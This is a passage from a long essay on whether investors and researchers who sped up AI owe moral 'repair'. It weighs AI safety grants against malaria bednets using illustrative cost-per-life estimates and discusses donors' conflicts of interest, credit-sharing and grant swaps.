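In 2025, before Anthropic went public, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit. Their spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They may have thought the gains weren't rightly theirs, or they may have wanted to answer suspicions about their motives as major funders of AI safety. The spokesperson's explanation fits both. Coefficient Giving, which they fund, has also put new money into causes other than AI. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion.

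The clearest case of Anthropic shares being used to repay a debt is FTX's, although the debt had nothing to do with AI. FTX had paid $500 million for its stake. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million after the exchange collapsed, and that the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. They were repaid because FTX had lost their money, regardless of whether it would have done more good buying bednets. A past contributor who owes a real debt for speeding up AI is in a similar position, except that no court has established whom he owes or how much.

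The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may become an even larger giver. In October 2025 it said it would initially commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", technical ways of protecting society from the risks of AI. It explained both as part of its mission to make AI benefit everyone. If it were repaying a debt for speeding up AI, the spending on AI resilience would look like repair, but it would have to explain the spending on health, since a new drug could greatly help a patient without making them any safer from AI.

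### Regret, research and resignation

The scientists who made today's AI possible have mostly had less money to give, and they have talked more openly about regret. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program that nearly all current AI depends on. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the "normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

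After winning a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret: guilt about doing something you knew was wrong, and regret about something you would do again in the same circumstances but which may turn out badly. He said he had only the second kind. This is very close to the agent-regret of Bernard Williams's lorry driver, because Hinton feels personally involved in what may happen but does not think he was at fault.

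Hinton gave half of his share of the prize money, about 350,000 Canadian dollars, to Water First, a charity that trains people in Indigenous communities in Canada to run their own water systems. Under the argument about Ruth, this looks like a mistake, because the money came from his work on AI and went to clean water. But Hinton can do much more for AI safety as a witness than as a donor. Any rich person could give a safety group that much money, while few people can warn a government about AI as one of its inventors. He seems to have used his reputation to help AI safety and given his money to another useful cause, although he has not explained the gift that way.

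Bengio changed what he works on. In 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work and would have put safety ahead of usefulness had he realised how quickly AI would advance. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build an AI system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own, and that could monitor systems that do. Its first backers, including Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, gave about $30 million. Bengio talks about this work mainly as a responsibility to his children and grandchildren, which he would have even if he had never worked on AI. His career in AI matters because it gave him skills that the project needs and few people have.

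Some younger staff have resigned. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril, and said he hoped to study poetry. Jacob Coxon resigned in September and then gave a warning that was more specific to AI. Resigning ends a person's contribution, and a public letter reveals some information. Neither undoes the work already done, and the employer can usually hire a replacement. If the person who left was the one arguing for caution in meetings, the company may become less careful.

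In July 2026, staff of rival companies jointly pressed for restraint by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement was not an apology, and most of the signatories presumably stayed in their jobs.

### Rotblat and the Rockefellers

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American project to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He resigned after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, and is usually said to be the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. He agreed to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his departure did little to make them reconsider their own work.

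Joseph Rotblat's later work was much more useful. He turned to medical physics and studied the effects of radiation on the body. After an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, he worked out that the bomb produced far more fallout than the public had been told. He then helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organization. This work required technical knowledge and the trust of Soviet and American scientists, but not a fortune.

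Saunders says he wishes he had followed Rotblat's example. He concludes from the history of the atomic bomb that anyone joining a race should write down in advance when they will stop, and keep checking whether the race is real. Rotblat had a condition for stopping and noticed when it was met. An investor who backed Anthropic because they expected it to stay behind the leading edge also had a condition, but may not have planned what to do when the company moved ahead.

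None of the wealthy Rockefeller heirs founded an oil company, but their ancestor John D. Rockefeller built Standard Oil, from which ExxonMobil descends. In 2014, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments. Its president made an investor's argument, that the founder, as a shrewd businessman, would by then have moved into clean energy. In 2016, the Rockefeller Family Fund singled out Exxon's conduct on climate change as morally reprehensible. Two heirs, Rebecca Rockefeller Lambert and Peter Gill Case, helped start a campaign in 2020 to oppose new oil and gas projects, with a promise of $30 million over ten years.

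If the heirs owe anything, they owe it as beneficiaries, like the grandson with the stolen picture on his wall. The case that they owe repair is weaker than it is for Conrad, who made the decisions himself. But they chose a cause closely tied to the source of their wealth, and some of them spent their money opposing the industry that produced it. This was easier because they had sold their shares, whereas a founder whose whole fortune is still in his company would be funding opposition that could make him poorer.

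### Whether contributors can judge their own repair

Suppose Conrad, with his $900 million in shares, is choosing between two grants. One would pay for research that makes chatbots more reliable. The other would support a law that would limit the size of new models and probably cut the value of his shares by a third. He might honestly conclude that the research is more promising. But that conclusion would also leave him $300 million better off, and neither he nor anyone else could easily tell how much the money influenced him.

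Wei Dai foresaw this problem in 2021, and it was one of his reasons for turning down Anthropic's invitation to invest. The company was then worth about $1 billion. He had also read a private document by Amodei and doubted that the company's founders would be careful enough. Investing would have given him a financial reason to think well of Anthropic but almost no power to make it safer, because the manager of a separate company would have held the votes for investors like him.

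Someone in an online discussion told Wei Dai that he could have invested in Anthropic and then criticised it publicly. Another participant replied that companies exclude investors who do this from later funding rounds, and that a shareholder who supports strict regulation is lobbying against his own financial interests. An investor also makes friends at the company, who will try to persuade him to take its side.

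Wei Dai declined to invest in large part because doing so might seem to endorse Anthropic, and Tallinn has said that this danger gave him pause too. He discussed it at the time with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had first persuaded him that AI was dangerous. He invested anyway. He refused a seat on Anthropic's board because he thought it would conflict with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Instead, he argued for appointing Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

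Since then, Tallinn has backed a pause that Anthropic wouldn't support and a cap on computing power that could have hurt every AI company he owned shares in, which is evidence that owning shares doesn't always keep people quiet. Remmelt Ellen thinks Tallinn's grants are still too gentle. Ellen told him that the legal measures on his list of priorities, such as certifying data centres, put little pressure on AI companies, and suggested funding local campaigns against new data centres. Tallinn agreed that the list needed updating and passed the criticism on. The mild measures could reflect bias or an honest view about which laws can pass, and Tallinn's shares make it harder for outsiders to rule out bias.

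The people who receive the money can develop the same conflict. TechCrunch valued Anthropic's fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion when the company's shares stood at $95. By 23 November the share price had fallen to $87.64 and the total to $144 billion. Each $1 drop in the share price therefore reduces future giving by about $1.6 billion. A safety group that expects to depend on this money has a reason to hesitate before supporting a law that would slow Anthropic down. People also move between the two sides. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president.

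Even an unbiased contributor might choose safety work that backfires. RLHF made AI systems easier to control but also easier to sell, and Tallinn told Hsu that much of safety researchers' technical work has helped AI companies make their systems more capable. He thinks it is easier to be sure of having an effect than to know whether the effect is good. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. A technique that removes 0.01 points of risk but brings powerful AI forward by three days leaves the total risk unchanged. If it brings AI forward by a week, the total risk rises and the donor who funded it owes more repair than before.

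That is a good reason to look hard at any grant whose results a developer would want to use in its next product, but not to give up on AI safety, because other forms of repair carry much less of this danger. Evidence from a former employee about a failed safety test does not make the next model more capable, and neither does a law that delays it. For actions that put other people at risk, Saunders suggests that benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks are not enough, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. Benefits ten times as large might be enough for someone confident of not making tenfold errors. Few safety projects that also improve products would clearly meet this standard, but Ruth doesn't need to fund the doubtful ones.

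Ruth can also reduce her own bias. Saunders thinks decisions about grave risks should at least involve people with no money or power at stake. Ruth could sell her shares before choosing where her repair money goes, or she could share what she knows about the field with a panel whose members own no AI shares and let them decide. One Anthropic employee wrote down before he joined what would make him resign, and resolved not to count his salary or the donations he had pledged as reasons to stay or keep quiet. He could easily break these promises, but having made them, he would be more likely to notice if he did.

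Ruth's shares could also bias her towards malaria charities, because funding bednets doesn't threaten the value of a stake in an AI company. A donor who would rather not think about her part in the AI race may also be relieved to hear that bednets do more good. They may well do more good, but if Ruth still owns $50 million of shares when she reaches that conclusion, she should ask someone who owns none to check her reasoning.

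## How the duty would change a donor's ranking

Suppose Ruth sells her shares and asks Daniel, who never owned any, to check her estimates of what a million dollars would achieve at each charity. They roughly agree. But the estimates leave out what Ruth did in 2021, and she has to decide whether and how that should affect her ranking.

### Ignore it, budget for it, weight it or pay it first

Claire Zabel, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, would leave the duty out of the ranking. She has argued that offsetting makes people think about their own record instead of the people who are suffering, and leads them to overlook suffering that nobody caused. Most of the suffering from malaria is of that kind. She grants that offsetting is better than doing nothing.

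She also thinks what counts as a matching repair is arbitrary. Suppose she buys milk from a badly treated cow. She could find that cow and do something nice for it, give to a charity for cows, give to a charity for all farmed animals, or give to whichever charity does the most good. Most people choose the charity for farmed animals, but she sees no principled reason to stop there. Similarly, Ruth could try to buy back sixteen minutes of delay, fund AI safety, fund work against any threat of extinction, or fund the best charity she can find.

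Zabel concedes that this is less of a problem for carbon dioxide, because one molecule is much like another. It is also less of a problem for extinction, though still a problem. If Ruth put a black ball in the bag, she can protect the same people by taking out any other black ball, such as an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone. So her duty may give her a reason to favour preventing extinction in general, with AI safety as only one way to do it.

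Founders Pledge's *Climate & lifestyle* also recommends ignoring past harm, in this case from carbon emissions. It argues that past emissions are irrelevant to where a consequentialist should give, and that if people have a right not to be harmed, a donation made even a month after the emission comes too late to undo the harm. It concludes that neither theory normally requires people to offset. This doesn't follow for the theory of rights, because people can owe compensation for harm they can't undo. A driver who breaks a cyclist's leg owes her the hospital bill, even though paying it doesn't undo the injury.

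The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Zabel that offsetting need not compete with effective giving. He had pledged 10 percent of his income to charity and regarded the other 90 percent as his own. He argued that people who don't mind him spending that money on a night out shouldn't mind him spending it on offsets. Ruth could likewise pay for repair out of the $40 million she means to keep, then rank causes for the other $10 million exactly as Daniel does. People treat other debts this way when they don't count a parking fine as charitable giving.

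Zabel was worried about people promoting offsets as an effective way to do good, while Alexander was defending how he used money he would never have donated. Another participant pointed out that both could be right. Their exchange raises the question of whether Ruth should fund the repair she owes from her donation budget or from a separate one. A separate budget has the advantage of not reducing what she gives to help children with malaria.

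A reader had already raised a tougher objection in the comments on *Ethics Offsets*, Alexander's essay defending flying if one pays to clean up more carbon than the flight emits. The reader argued that a man who can afford the offset could buy it and also cancel the flight, so he is only "negotiating with himself". Alexander answered that this reasoning would end with people spending everything they have on offsets. He thought it better to spend a high but limited share of one's resources on improving the world, and to pay for offsets out of the rest.

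Alexander also tests the idea on murder. He takes the price of saving a life to be $3,340, multiplies it by a hundred for safety, and asks whether a millionaire could give away $334,000 and then kill a man he dislikes. Alexander has no answer that satisfies him. But like Marvin's arson, this case is about whether an act is permitted, not about paying a debt.

A separate budget for repair is less helpful to donors who have no money to spare. Lesley made no profit from her gift to an AI laboratory. If she already gives away everything she doesn't need, any money she puts into repair has to come out of what she would have given to fight malaria, so she has to compare the two causes.

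A donor could weigh repair against other causes by multiplying the good that AI safety does by some factor, as Vera might count the caretaker in her own warehouse as three people. Or the donor could put repair first and give nothing to other causes until the debt is paid. This second approach fits Cordelli's view that debtors don't get to choose where the money goes.

### What it costs to save a life

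The calculations about Ruth that follow are illustrations. The most reliable number in them is the cost of saving a life from malaria. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* reports average costs for 2022 to 2024 of $5,500 per life saved at the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bednets, and $4,000 at the Malaria Consortium, which supplies preventive medicine.

In May 2026 GiveWell approved $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest grant it has ever recommended. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, which comes to about $4,100 per death prevented. Its cautious estimate of the grant's value is about a third of its best guess, and its optimistic one is 1.3 times the best guess. If the cost per death prevented varies inversely with the value, it could be anywhere from $3,200 to $12,200.

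Replaceability also lowers the grant's expected effect. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell expects only about 46 million more nets to reach people than would have without it. Without the grant, the Global Fund, an international body, would have spent $115 million of its own money buying and delivering nets. It will now spend that money delivering the nets the grant pays for. GiveWell also worries that other funders may give less to malaria because it is giving so much.

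Taking $5,000 as a round figure, a million dollars saves 200 lives.

No estimate for AI safety is nearly as solid. In 2026 a writer on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, guessed that another billion dollars for AI safety nonprofits would reduce the chance of AI seizing control from humans by 0.15 percentage points. If such a takeover would kill all eight billion people, the money would save 12 million lives on average, at about $83 each. A takeover might leave survivors, however, which would raise the cost per life saved. Counting future generations would lower it.

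At that price, a million dollars spent on AI safety does sixty times as much good as a million spent on malaria. Ruth and Daniel should therefore both give to AI safety, and Ruth's duty doesn't change which cause she should fund.

But the guess may be much too high. Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies how donors concerned about the long-term future should set priorities, thinks a year's work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth about 50 billion times as much as one extra dollar. If an extra billion dollars removes 0.15 points of risk, then by his ratio a year of that work removes 7.5 points. Someone who finds this hard to believe should lower at least one of the two figures.

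| If the LessWrong guess is | Cost per expected life | Expected lives per $1 million | Weight needed to match malaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | $83 | 12,000 | None |
| 100 times too high | $8,300 | 120 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | $83,000 | 12 | 17 |

Suppose that Ruth gives repair a weight of three. If the guess is 100 times too high, she counts the 120 lives as 360 and funds AI safety, while Daniel counts them as 120 and buys bednets. If the guess is 1,000 times too high, she counts 12 lives as 36, and both of them buy bednets. A weight of three changes the choice only if AI safety costs between $5,000 and $15,000 per expected life. Below $5,000 Daniel would fund it too, and above $15,000 Ruth wouldn't. That range is narrow, given that informed people could easily disagree about the cost by a factor of a thousand.

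People who think the risk from AI is small could still rank either AI safety or malaria first, depending on how much of that risk they think money can remove. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events, gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Anyone who accepts that figure has to reject the LessWrong guess, which would imply that $2.5 billion could remove the whole risk. But suppose an extra billion dollars removes one percent of whatever risk there is. It would then save about 304,000 expected lives at $3,300 each, which is still less than it costs to save a life from malaria. If it removes only a tenth of one percent, each life costs $33,000, and Ruth would need a weight of about seven to put AI safety first. The forecast dates from before the release of ChatGPT,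 and AI has since advanced faster than most of those forecasters expected.

Doubts about the grants can also lead to a low figure. If Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the LessWrong guess is right and a 90 percent chance that her grant achieves nothing, the average cost is $830 per life, and AI safety still ranks well ahead. Some people distrust this sort of averaging, but a simpler problem is that the calculation leaves out possible harm. RLHF, for example, may have done harm by making chatbots easier to sell. If there is a 10 percent chance that the grant helps as much as the LessWrong writer thinks and a 9 percent chance that it does equal harm, the average benefit is one hundredth of his guess. So someone can believe that an AI safety grant has a 10 percent chance of doing that much good and still need a weight of 1.7 to prefer it.

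### How much a contributor owes

If past contributors together raised the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, they caused 800,000 expected deaths. Someone responsible for one percent of that would have to prevent 8,000 expected deaths to make up for it.

Ruth's debt might be larger or smaller than her share of a funding round suggests. If she raised the risk by one in a billion, she has eight expected deaths to make up for. If she brought powerful AI forward by sixteen minutes, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, she has about 2,900 expected deaths to make up for. But Stein-Perlman thinks that betting on big AI companies has a negligible effect on AI progress. If he is right, people who bought shares in companies that were already large owe almost nothing.

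| Cost per expected life | 8 expected deaths | 2,900 expected deaths | 8,000 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $670 | $240,000 | $670,000 |
| $8,300 | $67,000 | $24 million | $67 million |
| $83,000 | $670,000 | $240 million | $670 million |

Repair takes the least money when safety grants work well, and in that case everyone should be funding AI safety anyway. It takes far more when the grants hardly work. A contributor who spent $670 million to prevent 8,000 expected deaths could have saved 134,000 people from malaria. If he put repair first without limit, he would in effect give each person he endangered at least 17 times as much weight as a person at risk of malaria. That seems too much for someone in Vera's position, since her choice was already hard with five people in the other warehouse.

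Putting repair first is more plausible with a limit. Ruth could stop once she has given up her profit of $49.8 million. She might also put repair first only while it costs no more than some multiple of what malaria work would cost to save the same number of lives, but then she would be giving repair a weight.

In the middle case, AI safety costs $8,300 per expected life and Ruth owes $24 million. Under the four approaches, she would spend this year's money as follows.

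| Approach | To AI safety | To bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the debt | $0 | $10 million |
| Pay it from a separate budget | $24 million, from the money she meant to keep | $10 million |
| Give repair a weight of 1.5 | $0 | $10 million |
| Give repair a weight of 3 | $10 million | $0 |
| Put repair first | $10 million | $0 |

If she puts repair first, or gives it a weight of three, her giving to AI safety will repay the debt in about two years and five months. By then she will have removed as much risk as she added, so she will have the same reasons as Daniel and should buy bednets. If she owes only $67,000, she could repay it immediately and give 99 percent of this year's money to malaria. A finite debt can therefore change a donor's ranking only until she has repaid it. If she applies the weight to AI safety for the rest of her life, she counts the same debt more than once.

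If Conrad's company is still adding to the danger, he could give generously for decades without catching up.

### Who gets credit for what a grant achieves

To know when she has finished, Ruth needs to know how much risk her grants remove. Donors who share a project can easily count the same result several times. Kaplan (2024) gives an example in *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed*. Alice, Charles and Mike run a project that saves one animal from being born on a factory farm. The project would fail if any of them dropped out, so each can truthfully say that the animal would not have been saved without them. If each of them uses this to make up for an animal they ate, they will have counted three animals as offset after saving one.

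Kaplan thinks it would be better to share the credit using the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages what each person adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. Alice, Charles and Mike then get credit for a third of an animal each. The Shapley value can also give people more credit than they seem to deserve. If two people work on a project that either could have finished alone, each gets half the credit even though neither made a difference. Kaplan tentatively suggests using either the Shapley value or the difference the person made, whichever is lower.

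Repair can become much more expensive if donors can claim only a share of what their grants achieve. Kaplan supposes that a typical animal welfare campaign has eight people or groups who could each have stopped it. A safety grant also depends on others, including the researchers, the developer that has to adopt their method and perhaps a regulator. If Ruth can claim only an eighth of what her grants achieve, she would have to give about $190 million instead of $24 million.

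A reader of Kaplan's post explained why donors seldom worry about exaggerating their own part in what a charity achieves. They exaggerate it by about the same factor for each charity they compare, so the order stays the same. Someone repaying a debt, however, needs to know the actual amount. The reader added that some people will want to be 99 percent sure they have repaid enough. They may never be that sure if the work they fund has more than a one percent chance of making things worse. AI safety grants may well carry that much risk, so Ruth can only hope to repay her debt on average.

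The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defended the ordinary method of asking what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Charles and Mike always buy offsets for the animals they eat, and will count this project towards their totals. If Alice joins them, the project spares one animal, but the two men skip two other offsets, so one more animal ends up on a farm. The ordinary method therefore gives the right answer if Alice includes how other people will respond. Ruth would likewise need to ask whether her grant will lead other contributors to think they have made up for their part.

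Requiring Ruth to treat blame and credit alike doesn't narrow the range. If she counts only the difference she made, and other investors would have supplied nine-tenths of her money, she has 290 expected deaths to make up for. She also takes full credit for her grants, so at $8,300 per death averted she owes $2.4 million. If she instead ignores replaceability and accepts her proportional share of the blame, she has 2,900 expected deaths to make up for. If she also takes only an eighth of the credit, she owes about $190 million, eighty times as much.

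### What the rich may owe the poor

If Thomas Pogge is right, Ruth owes something to people who might die of malaria as well as to the people she endangered. The comparison so far has included only the second duty. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge argues that the governments of rich countries, acting in their citizens' names, uphold international rules that foreseeably keep many people poor when better rules are possible. For example, whoever seizes power in a country can legally sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the population to repay the debts. Pogge concludes that citizens of rich countries are harming the poor as well as failing to help them, and that they should make up for it by working for reform or protecting the victims.

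Critics such as Mathias Risse reply that people in most poor countries live longer and earn more than their ancestors did, so the global order has probably helped them. Pogge thinks we should instead compare how the poor do now with how they would do under fair rules that the world could actually adopt, because a man who beats his children less each year is still harming them. The argument about AI also depends on which comparison is used.

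If Pogge is right, giving to malaria charities is partly repair as well. Suppose this doubles its weight for both Ruth and Daniel, so that a million dollars spent on bednets now counts as 400 lives. At $8,300 per expected life, Ruth counts a million dollars for AI safety as 360 lives, so she should buy bednets, though without the debt Pogge describes she would have funded AI safety. Daniel counts the same million for AI safety as 120 lives, so he should buy bednets too. Ruth still gives AI safety three times as much weight, relative to aid, as Daniel does, so the conclusion of the six-step argument holds, but it no longer changes which cause she funds.

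If Ruth has two debts, putting repair first doesn't help her choose between them. The AI debt has a definite end, while the one Pogge describes doesn't, because the rules go on harming people every year. That might be a reason to pay off the AI debt first, as people sometimes clear a small loan before a mortgage. She might equally have reason to start with the debt to people who are dying now, because someone with malaria can't wait as easily as someone facing a one-in-a-billion risk.

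### Swapping grants

Suppose Ruth decides that she owes $1 million to AI safety, and Daniel is about to spend $1 million on bednets. They agree to swap, so Ruth buys the bednets, Daniel funds the safety research, and each charity gets what it would have got without the swap. Ruth seems to have paid her debt, just as someone who breaks a window can hire a glazier instead of repairing it himself.

They might have good reasons to swap donations. Effective altruists in different countries already do this so that both donors can claim tax relief. Daniel also has no history with AI companies, so he may be better at choosing between a research grant that would help a developer and a campaign that would annoy it.

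In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that each side of such a deal has to trust the other about what would have happened without it. If Daniel had always intended to fund AI safety, the swap adds no money to that cause, and Ruth's donation has only funded bednets. Daniel could mislead her about this without lying, since people often don't know what they would have done.

The swap is also harder to defend if Daniel offers a discount. He might think AI safety is almost as good as bednets, and agree to move his $1 million there if Ruth gives just $100,000 to malaria. AI safety then gains $1 million, Ruth spends a tenth of that, and the malaria charity loses $900,000. As with the boater who pays Ned to stay at home, Berkey's rule would still have Ruth spend at least what it would cost to remove the risk she added. That seems right, because otherwise most of the money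 for her repair would be money that would have protected children from malaria.

Swaps work only for money. Ruth can't give Daniel her memories of what the company told its first investors, or have him apologise for her.

### What happens as more money arrives

The LessWrong writer estimates that AI safety nonprofits will receive about $1.6 billion in 2026, three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving, and that the total has been growing by about 60 percent a year. A year earlier, *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the nonprofit Manifund, put safety spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars and AI spending in the hundreds of billions.

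By Stein-Perlman's figure, $1.6 billion for AI safety does as much good as $50 billion would if every dollar were only as useful as the next one. The average dollar is therefore worth about thirty times the next, so returns have already fallen a long way. According to a guess in an earlier LessWrong post, doubling the rate of spending would roughly halve what an extra dollar achieves.

If the cost per expected life saved through AI safety rises in proportion to spending, and $83 is the right figure today, spending would have to rise sixtyfold, to about $96 billion a year, before malaria prevention became equally cost-effective. If the true cost is already $8,300, doubling spending would raise it to about $17,000, and giving AI safety a weight of three would no longer put it ahead. At the present rate of growth, spending would double in about eighteen months.

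Returns to aid are falling too. In 2026 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation backed a one-off increase in aid funding. As part of this increase, Coefficient Giving has halved the standard its global health and wellbeing grants must meet, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). It will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, which implies a previous limit of $50. GiveWell has lowered its standard from eight times its benchmark to six.

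This matters because a ranking depends on what the next dollar would do, while $5,000 is closer to an average. GiveWell rated the Congo grant at sixteen times its benchmark, so a grant that only just met the new standard might cost about $11,000 for each death it prevented. This estimate is rough because the rating also counts benefits other than lives saved. AI safety, at $8,300, would then rank higher for both Daniel and Ruth, so her duty again makes no difference to the ranking.

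Coefficient Giving also gives a reason why people who expect powerful AI soon might spend more on aid now. If the technology goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor people need far less help later. Money the foundation saves for aid in the 2030s might therefore do less good than money spent on bednets today.

Donors also have to decide when to fund safety work. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports Will MacAskill's argument that large donors should invest now and give most of their money during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI would rapidly improve itself. MacAskill estimates that such a donor might give 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would raise that share to 30 to 50 percent, because it expects the supply of donations to grow faster than AI investments do.

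Waiting to give is harder to justify for a donor who owes repair. Daniel can reasonably hold his money back if he thinks it will do more good later. If Ruth does the same, the people she endangered bear the extra risk while she waits. Her debt may also grow. If an extra dollar achieves half as much once spending has doubled, she will then owe $48 million instead of the $24 million she owes today.

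Eventually there may be more money for AI safety than anyone can use. The LessWrong writer thinks that over $100 billion in today's money will be available, mostly from Anthropic shares, and that funding AI safety nonprofits until AI far surpasses humans would take only about $7 billion. Even if donors find other good uses for some of the rest, such as paying for AI systems to do safety research, a grant from Ruth might then replace money that somebody else would have given. Investors denied that they had sped AI up on the grounds that someone else would have made their contribution. By the same reasoning, a repair counts for little if someone else would have made it.

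Ruth would still owe a debt then, just as you should pay back a neighbour who has already mended the window you broke. If Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation has funded the safety work that Ruth would have funded, she could repay it by covering something else it was going to pay for, which could well be bednets. According to Coefficient Giving (2026), the foundation supplied $212 million of the $276 million for the Congo. Ruth might therefore make up for the danger from AI by preventing malaria. But if the LessWrong writer is right that AI safety nonprofits could still make good use of more money, she can't repay her debt this way yet.
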